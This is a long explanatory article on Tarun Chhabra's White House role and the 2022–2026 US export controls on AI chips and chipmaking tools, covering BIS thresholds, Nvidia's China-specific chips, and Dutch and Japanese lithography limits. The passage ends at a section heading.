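# Tarun Chhabra and the 2023–2024 tightening of US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

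## Chhabra's White House post and the October 2022 controls

Tarun Chhabra ran technology and national security policy on the National Security Council (NSC) staff under President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025. The NSC staff works in the White House and coordinates security policy across government departments. In those four years, the United States set out to deny China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The first broad controls came in October 2022, and the government tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. Anthropic favors strict chip controls, so his statements since joining it are those of an interested party.

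Chips gave Washington unusual leverage. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced processors working together, and China depended on the few companies that could supply them or the machines used to make them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Nvidia and AMD in the United States among the leading suppliers of processors. For chipmaking tools, it lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American firms.

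### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its basic tool is the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology. Each entry has a technical description and specifies the countries to which it applies. Anyone sending a listed item to one of those countries needs a license from BIS for that transaction.

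BIS announces in advance how it will judge license applications. Exporters have a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a "presumption of denial" BIS expects to refuse, and the policy works largely by discouraging applications. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under Biden, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a think-tank event, that companies do not waste time applying for licenses they know they will not get, so approval rates leave out sales that nobody attempts.

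The Entity List restricts exports by customer rather than by product. It names foreign organizations to which exports need a license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of BIS's October 2022 rule, describes how organizations are added and removed. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds an organization by majority vote and removes one by unanimous vote.

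Two further rules extend US export controls to goods made abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or tools. If a Chinese firm designs a restricted chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC needs a US license to deliver it, even if the chip never enters the United States. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods whose US content exceeds a set share, which can be zero.

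The first Trump administration learned why such reach mattered after it put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in 2019. Suppliers concluded that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports. Gregory Allen of CSIS recalls the episode in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which reconstructs chip policy from more than two dozen interviews with current and former officials. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to close the gap.

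The NSC staff's job is to bring the departments to a common position, which BIS then turns into regulation. The staff cannot issue these rules itself, so an official in Chhabra's post had to work through decisions made by the departments, the national security advisor and finally the president.

### Chhabra's path to the NSC staff

Chhabra, a lawyer by training, wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015 and then served on President Obama's NSC staff until 2017. He returned to the White House in 2021 as senior director for technology and national security, according to ICAS's April 2021 profile, *Tarun Chhabra*, which also quotes his earlier view that China might prove "a more formidable threat to democracy and liberal values" than the Soviet Union had been. He later rose to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. The job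 covered AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology, as well as export controls, investment rules and data security.

Between his two periods in government, Chhabra worked at the Brookings Institution and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to The Wire China, CSET scholars including Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China. All three joined the administration, as did Jason Matheny, who had led CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at a congressional commission on AI that recommended export controls in 2021.

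During the presidential transition, the incoming team already had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking tools. The plan then grew to cover AI chips as well, and to use the foreign direct product rule to bind companies in other countries. Biden had approved it by early 2022. That August, when Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100 processor, officials privately told the company that it needed a license to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

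### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the rule appeared, Biden's national security advisor publicly explained the reasons for it. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the older policy as a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Under such a policy, an older generation of chips becomes safe to sell when American companies bring out a new one. For advanced logic and memory chips (the kinds that process and store data), Sullivan wanted a lead as large as the country could keep. The case rests on four premises, drawn from the speech and from BIS's reasons for the rule.

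1. A few technologies raise a country's abilities in many fields at once. Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and advanced chips "foundational".
2. China's armed forces will benefit from what China's companies can buy. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove barriers between the two, and BIS argued that it also makes a military order harder to tell from a civilian one.
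3. China means to overtake the United States in technology and will spend almost without limit to do it.
4. Export controls can wear an adversary down over time. Sullivan's evidence was Russia, which after the sanctions of early 2022 was putting dishwasher chips into military equipment.

If all four premises hold, selling China chips one generation behind the latest helps a military rival catch up, and a fixed gap is the wrong target. The premise about wearing an adversary down had the least evidence at the time. It drew on about seven months of sanctions against Russia, and that October Estevez acknowledged a CNAS report that had found their long-run effect still uncertain.

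Chhabra has defended the change by pointing to the Cold War. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk interview from September 2025, when he already worked for Anthropic, he cited CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. He said CoCom did not aim to let the Soviets have technology two generations old. That approach, known as "n minus 2", came into favor after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival preparing for war with it. Chhabra argued that China is preparing for such a war and that the approach therefore needs revisiting.

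The argument shows that the two-generation gap was a choice suited to a quiet period, not the natural policy. It cannot show that the largest possible lead is the right choice now, because that depends on how one reads China's intentions and on what the policy costs. The costs are also quite different from those of the Cold War. China accounted for 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China, while the Soviet Union was never a customer on that scale for an American chip company.

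Former officials told The Wire China that Biden urged his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. Sullivan called the compromise "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would restrict few things but restrict them severely. The rule roughly followed that approach.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

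The best-known part was a new entry on the Commerce Control List for advanced chips. A chip needed a license for export to China if it reached two thresholds at once.

The first was a performance score of 4,800. An exporter computes the score by multiplying the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values the chip handles. Multiplying by bit length puts different chips on one scale, since a processor can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. BIS later named this measure total processing performance (TPP).

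The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The figure counts traffic in both directions but excludes traffic with the chip's working memory. It was included on the assumption, described in CSIS's guide, that AI developers need both strong processors and the means to connect large numbers of them to get their computing power.

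Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the entry did not cover a processor with a score of 6,400 but a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon used this gap to sell the A800 and H800 to China.

A good deal of the rule dealt with how China makes chips. It added to the control list a group of tools for depositing thin layers of metal and other materials on a wafer, tools that only American companies made. It also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knew that it would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave exporters the thresholds for such a factory:

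- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below (the figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller is more advanced);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less, a measure of how tightly the circuit lines sit together;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Americans needed a license to service equipment in those factories, even equipment with no US content. Exporters needed one for parts that would help China build its own chipmaking tools.

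A separate test covered supercomputers capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centers and the AI company SenseTime, to more foreign-made goods. Most license applications faced a presumption of denial, but BIS reviewed applications for factories in China case by case if the factories belonged to companies from the US or allied countries. BIS expected about 1,700 additional license applications a year.

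Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, told exporters that the rule was meant to achieve the lead Sullivan had described. The design of the chip test supports this. Unlike a sliding scale, which would have raised the permitted level as technology advanced, the test used fixed thresholds with no provision for raising them. If BIS left them unchanged, China would fall further behind the frontier with each new generation of processors.

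### The objection from civilian use

Most chips that cross these thresholds are used for civilian work. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Estevez that the harm to China's economy was foreseeable and might exceed the harm to its military, and asked whether BIS had weighed one against the other. Estevez answered that economic harm could be a consideration but that national security would trump it. He added that the rule affected only the top end of the industry and left China free to make chips for washing machines and airbags.

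That answer addresses older chips but not advanced ones. A score of 4,800 is the same whether the processor trains a missile-guidance system or a translation service. When an exporter asked how BIS had defined AI, Kendler said the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters and don't use a definition of AI.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pressed Chhabra on the same point three years later. Schneider's rough guess was that half a percent to two percent of the chips go directly to nuclear modeling or similar work, while the vast majority go to commerce. Chhabra replied that dual-use technology will end up serving the security forces of a country that is planning military operations against the United States, and that some collateral harm has to be accepted. How much harm to accept depends on what the technology can do. If it could be transformative, he said, "then you take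 more risk on that front."

Chhabra's example was cloud computing. Chinese cloud companies already sell computing and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies, and he saw no reason why they wouldn't sell AI too. This is a fair answer to the two-percent figure, because counting chips by their first purpose misses a company that trains a model on chips it bought for ordinary business and then offers the model to the army without transferring any chips.

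The reply is weaker as a guide to where controls should stop. Almost any productive technology eventually helps an army, and Chhabra singles out AI chips because he expects AI to be transformative soon. Someone who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the controls' burden on civilians. Discussing how officials had explained the policy, Chhabra conceded that AI language models were a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modeling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand, and that those uses were too small for export controls to affect much. BIS did name military AI among its reasons, so the published case was not a pretense, but by the account of Chhabra, who coordinated the policy, the controls could do least about its most alarming examples.

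Speaking for his employer, Anthropic, Chhabra said that American hardware should not power Chinese data centers, whether to help them reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies", which include Anthropic. By contrast, Estevez had insisted in 2022 that the controls were purely about national security.

### How much of the policy was Chhabra's

The largest and least supported claim about Chhabra's role comes from official biographies. The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* says he "led the development of US policy on export controls" and gives him the same role in industrial strategy, investment controls and data security. Conference biographies usually start from text supplied by the speaker or the speaker's employer, so this one is decent evidence of what his job covered but poor evidence of what he achieved in it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun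 Chhabra*, from February 2026, lists the same White House post but makes no claim about export controls.

Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the 2022 policy and credited him with winning the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. One, formerly at Commerce, said that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that the White House team stretched existing law as far as it would go. Praise from Commerce carries some weight because that department often wanted weaker controls than the White House did. But the officials are anonymous and were speaking in 2025, when the second Trump administration was loosening chip controls and those who had worked on them had a reason to defend their record. They also described the policy as a group effort, backed by Sullivan and approved by the president.

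Chhabra may have contributed to the doctrine, though the evidence is thin. Schneider brought up Sullivan's phrase "as large of a lead as possible" right after noting that Chhabra had been a speechwriter. Chhabra defended the idea at some length but did not say whether he had written the line.

The dispute between the White House and Commerce shows how much power the White House had as coordinator. Before the October 2023 update, officials argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed allowing one "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other three departments and the White House rejected it. Four former officials confirmed the debate to The Wire China; the detail about the A800 comes from one person. Raimondo favored extending controls to more countries and supported other tightening measures. On the chip threshold,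 though, Commerce, which writes the rules, lost to a coalition that wanted to control more chips, and assembling such coalitions was the NSC staff's work. Chhabra's own part in that argument is not on record, and neither The Wire China's reporting nor any of the biographies ties him to a particular clause of the 2023 or 2024 rules.

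## October 2023: how the chip thresholds were redrawn

On October 17, 2023, BIS released a new test for advanced chips, ending the argument inside the government over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it combined a high performance score with fast links to other chips. The new rule, which took effect on November 17, dropped the condition on links and added one on how densely a chip packs its computing power. It also extended the controls to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

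### Why slower links made little difference

Nvidia's A100 processor exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the 2022 limit. To make the A800, Nvidia cut that bandwidth to 400 and left the computing speed unchanged. It then made the H800 in much the same way from the newer H100, whose links run at 900. Published figures for the H800's bandwidth differ, but engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained its V3 model on H800s, give 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 also lost most of the H100's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI training does not.

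Training a large model means dividing the work among many chips, which alternate between computing and exchanging intermediate results. Slower links lengthen the exchanges but don't slow the computing. Engineers can hide part of the delay by having each chip work on one batch of data while results from another are in transit, and a buyer can make up the rest by using more chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

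In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of chips below the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 was a top seller in China by then, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023).

### Total processing performance and performance density

The new test starts with the old performance score (trillions of operations per second times bit length), now called total processing performance (TPP) and defined more tightly. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' datasheets. Exporters must use the speed for ordinary ("dense") calculations, not the doubled figure Nvidia also advertises, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

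Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimeters, which includes only logic silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, typically at 16 nanometers or below. Memory stacked beside the processor does not count. Otherwise, a designer could lower a chip's calculated density by attaching memory or cheap silicon made with an older process.

A chip designed or marketed for data centers needs a license if it has either:

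- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Below that is a band of chips that an exporter may ship to China after notifying BIS. A data-center chip is in the band if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

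The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 days to object. If they do, the exporter has to apply for a license. Exporters cannot use the procedure for sales to military buyers.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer divided an A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, below the 4,800 threshold, and together they would match the original's performance. But each would also have a third of the A100's area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a license. The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so if the designer made four chips instead, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and need no license. The buyer would then have to connect more chips, which would reduce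 speed and use more power. Mounting them on one circuit board would not avoid the controls because, as CSET explains, BIS adds up the performance of everything on a board.

CSET suggests that BIS wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that this change alone would also have restricted discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density separates new chips from old ones because newer manufacturing fits more computing into the same area.

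### The sums for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has published the speeds and die areas of all these chips except the H20, a later design for China whose specifications the trade press reported in late 2023. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with much of its computing power disabled. All speeds below are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Speed × bit length = TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
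|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | License: above 4,800 and above 5.92 |
| H100 and H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | License: above 4,800 and above 5.92 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Neither: below 2,400 and below 3.2 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 = 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.68 | Notification: above 4,800, but a gaming card |

The A800 exceeds the main threshold by only 4 percent. Nvidia could have disabled a few of its circuits to bring the TPP down to 4,700 and kept nearly all of the chip's value. But the trimmed chip would have a density of 5.69, which falls in the lower band, so Nvidia would have to notify BIS before selling it to China. The H800 has more than three times the permitted TPP, so light trimming would not bring it under the main threshold.

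A consumer chip, meaning one neither designed nor marketed for data centers, is exempt from the control if its TPP is below 4,800. At or above that figure, it needs only the notification, whatever its density. CSET expects officials and lawyers to decide which chips qualify by looking at the designer's advertising and at features useful only in data centers, such as a high-bandwidth connection. Buyers can still put gaming cards in servers, so the exemption relies on the cards being awkward to use that way in large numbers. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China with a TPP of about 4,700, so it did not need the notification required for the RTX 4090.

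### More countries, and a test of who owns the buyer

The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. BIS extended them to another 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through them. BIS presumes denial of export license applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It presumes approval for the other countries covered, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, unless the buyer belongs to a company from an embargoed country.

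That exception is part of a broader test based on where the buyer is headquartered. A controlled chip now needs a license anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse a sale of H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and approve one to a French cloud company there, but it would judge a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent evasion.

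The test applied to buying chips but not to renting them, so a Chinese company could still pay an American or other foreign cloud provider for time on H100s in a data center outside China. BIS knew of the gap and asked for public comments on it.

Chinese firms could also design their own chips and have them made in Taiwan. BIS placed two Chinese chip developers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List with their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip factory anywhere now needs a license to ship chips it has made for these organizations. For other customers, BIS told factories to treat a design as a warning sign if it has more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion) and will use high-bandwidth memory. A factory cannot easily work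 out TPP from a customer's design files, CSET notes, but it can check for these features and then ask questions.

### Designing to the line

Under a fixed threshold, chip designers know exactly how good a product they may sell. Nvidia had already built two chips around the 2022 limits, and critics of fixed thresholds expected it to do the same again. At a defense forum in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the chip let China do AI, she would put export controls on it "the very next day".

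Nvidia's H20 tested that warning by staying just within the rule. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids the notification band only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic silicon. Chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure. A single-die chip therefore has an effective TPP ceiling just under 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368.

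Raimondo's warning did not deter Nvidia, which began selling the H20 in China in 2024. She never restricted the chip. The December 2024 controls covered memory, chipmaking tools and foreign-made goods, and the H20 was still on sale when she left office in January 2025.

The threshold worked better than the objection implies. The H20 has 15 percent of the H800's TPP, so a buyer would need nearly seven of them to match one H800 in raw computing. Companies will always design to a limit, which does no harm if the limit is on the right quantity. In 2023 BIS made Nvidia cut computing power, which matters a great deal for training, whereas the 2022 rule had let it cut link speed, which mattered little.

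Because the new test no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, along with faster memory than the standard H100 had. A chip running a finished language model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 is far more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. The rule was written to limit training and left this second use largely unrestricted, although running models has become a large part of AI companies' demand for chips.

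### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license to export the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two properties missing from the 2023 test. Three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration quietly reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

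In December 2025, after an autumn summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the license threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score.

BIS permitted this without raising the threshold. In January 2026 it issued a rule under which it would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The chips still needed a license, but BIS no longer presumed that it would refuse one. The United States also takes 25 percent through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China under the arrangement first enter the United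 States, where the tariff is charged.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security advisor, told The Verge that month (*Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*) that his team had run planning exercises on AI competition with China but had never considered that the United States might roll back its own controls. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said. His excuse is reasonable, since the first Trump administration had begun the policy that Biden's built on. But the admission also points to a weakness in how the Biden team made the controls. They were regulations, and most of their force came from how BIS intended to judge license applications, which a later administration could change with another regulation and no vote in Congress.

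Sullivan called the H200 decision a gift to China, whose main constraint in AI is chips rather than money, power or talent. He feared that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba would use American chips to build data centers around the world and run Chinese models in them. The chip industry argues, as its trade association did in October 2023, that broad controls without allied support push foreign customers toward other suppliers. Sullivan replied that China intends to replace American chips whatever Washington does. He also pointed out that Nvidia's market value had risen from under $400 billion in 2022 to several trillion dollars with the controls in place. That growth shows Nvidia could thrive without unrestricted sales to China, though Chinese chipmakers may still have gained from its absence.

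Beijing then held the chips back, which did not quite fit either side's account. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. American reluctance does not seem to have been the cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

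China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, that August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. If the companies use those chips abroad, they will be building the overseas data centers that Sullivan warned about.

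Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and that about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Sullivan had correctly described Beijing's aim of reducing dependence on American technology, but he expected China to take these chips eagerly, and it turned many of them away in pursuit of that aim.

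### The rule on rented chips

In November 2026, the government addressed the cloud gap that BIS had left open three years earlier. Under a rule in force since November 19, exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The requirement applies worldwide. It also covers data centers that take on such customers after buying their chips, and operators already serving them have 90 days to obtain a license.

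"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s or H200s at 15,832 TPP each, or a little over a third of the computing power on which DeepSeek trained V3. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count as one if a network lets them share work as a single system. A Chinese customer could presumably stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would be workable for running finished models for users.

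The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual credit. In Chhabra's time, the White House shaped such rules through the departments, and BIS issued them as its own work.

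Controls on renting chips don't stop people from smuggling them. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators from both parties pressed him on the subject.

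## Chipmaking tools and the talks with the Netherlands and Japan

Limits on chip sales achieve less if China can buy the machines to make the same chips itself. American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tools, but ASML in the Netherlands and a few Japanese firms dominate others, especially those for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The October 2022 rule stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced factories, and its long-term success depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments placing similar limits on their own companies.

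### The problem of backfilling

If American firms stop selling a tool to China and a foreign firm supplies a substitute, the American firms lose revenue and China still gets its machines. Officials call this backfilling. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes how it might have happened. Dutch and Japanese companies had seen little point in spending billions of dollars to compete in categories that American firms dominated, but a large Chinese market closed to the Americans could have made the investment worthwhile. A foreign firm might then have developed the missing tools for China and gone on to challenge the Americans elsewhere.

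CSIS estimated, without showing a calculation, that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The danger of such help was still real, because Tokyo Electron already made etching and deposition machines and had the engineers to make more.

Washington still acted first, for two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy equipment because they expected controls, and a long negotiation would have given them time to stockpile. The administration also wanted to show its allies that it wouldn't ask them to accept costs it had not accepted itself. It could risk acting first because nearly every Chinese chip factory used American tools, and the rule singled out 11 types that had no foreign substitute.

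### What EUV and immersion DUV machines do

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The Dutch government has kept ASML from exporting these machines to China since 2019.

Immersion DUV machines are one generation older. They use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometers and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus more sharply. ASML leads this market too, and Japan's Nikon is the other supplier.

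The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of civilian goods with military uses, did not cover immersion machines. Its list includes a lithography machine if the smallest feature it can print is 45 nanometers or less, calculated as

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For an ASML immersion machine the sum is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometers, which is above the limit.

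The formula leaves out multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker prints one layer in several slightly shifted passes to get finer lines than one pass allows. The method is slow and wastes more chips, but it can produce advanced processors without EUV. Changing the Wassenaar list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, so any limit on immersion machines would have to come from the Dutch and Japanese governments.

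### The January 2023 understanding

In early November 2022, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2022), that Chhabra and Estevez were due to travel to the Netherlands that month. The Americans wanted to widen the range of machines that ASML would not sell to China, but people familiar with the plans did not expect an agreement from that round of talks. According to the version in AJOT, a transport trade journal, the NSC, the Commerce Department and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment.

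The story places Chhabra in the talks but describes only a planned trip. News reports of the main rounds in 2023 and 2024 name Jake Sullivan or Estevez instead. Chhabra may well have attended some of those rounds, since he later spoke of long experience in such diplomacy, but his part in them is not on the public record.

That December, BIS put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped in the talks with the Dutch and Japanese. ASML and Nikon had less reason to fear losing Chinese customers to a local rival if that rival could not easily buy foreign parts.

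President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers separately in January 2023. After his meeting on January 17, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, reported only "gradual progress". CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Dutch resented what they saw as American bullying and were reluctant to give up sales by their biggest technology company. Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* that both countries agreed on January 27, after talks in Washington led by Sullivan, to bar some shipments of their most advanced machines.

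The three governments announced nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details were still unsettled. CSIS's sources confirmed two elements: limits on advanced lithography machines and a commitment to prevent backfilling of American tools. ASML said it knew no details (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*).

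CSIS attributed the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation. It also pointed out that the Dutch could tighten their policy without publishing anything, by moving some license applications from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Secrecy made it easier for the allies to agree, but outsiders couldn't tell what they had promised.

### The Japanese and Dutch rules

Both governments turned the understanding into national rules that year.

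| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 31, 2023 | March 2023, with the full text on June 30 |
| In force | July 23, 2023 | September 1, 2023 |
| Tools covered | 23 types, for cleaning, deposition, annealing (heat treatment), lithography, etching and testing | Newer immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools |
| Main companies | Tokyo Electron and about nine others | ASML and ASM International |
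| Legal basis | Foreign trade law of 1949 | Public security clause of the EU's export control regulation |

Japan's list was broader than observers had expected, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan had not coordinated the list with the United States, that it applied to all regions and that it was not a ban. The Dutch text did not name China either. Nishimura's denial of coordination is hard to reconcile with the January agreement, but the wording suited countries that wanted to limit exports to China without openly singling it out.

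CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* records that the Dutch cited the EU clause on public security for their export controls. They therefore did not have to tie each machine to a weapons program. In early 2023, CSIS had expected them to use a different clause, on goods that might contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles. It suggested that Washington had stressed China's nuclear supercomputers partly to remind the Dutch that they could use that clause.

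ASML had licenses to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, so some reports date the Dutch controls to January 2024. China rose from ASML's third-largest market in 2022 to its second-largest in 2023.

### The October 2023 rule and the older ASML machines

On October 17, 2023, BIS revised the chip thresholds and issued a rule on chipmaking tools. Part of that rule concerned immersion machines that the Dutch had not placed under export controls.

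The Dutch limit depended on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one printed pattern with another. Multiple patterning fails if the passes don't line up. The Netherlands controlled immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers or less, and BIS added those with errors of up to 2.4 nanometers. For these older machines, BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero if the buyer was an advanced chip factory in China, so a single American part was enough to require a US license.

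The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023) identified one such model as the Twinscan NXT1930Di, which Dutch law still allowed ASML to sell to China. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats complained in parliament that "unilaterally the rules have been changed" and said the country was throwing away its economic jewels.

The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied that the United States had a right to make its own security analysis and that the change affected sales to only six Chinese factories. She also wanted the EU to have a larger say in such decisions. ASML expected no effect on its long-term financial outlook. The immediate cost was small, and the protest was largely about who should decide what a Dutch company may export.

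The American rule's zero threshold did not apply if the country exporting the machine also controlled it. In September 2024, the Netherlands adopted the limit the Americans had set and began requiring its own licenses for more of ASML's immersion machines, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML could again apply for licenses to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

### Servicing and the threat of wider US controls

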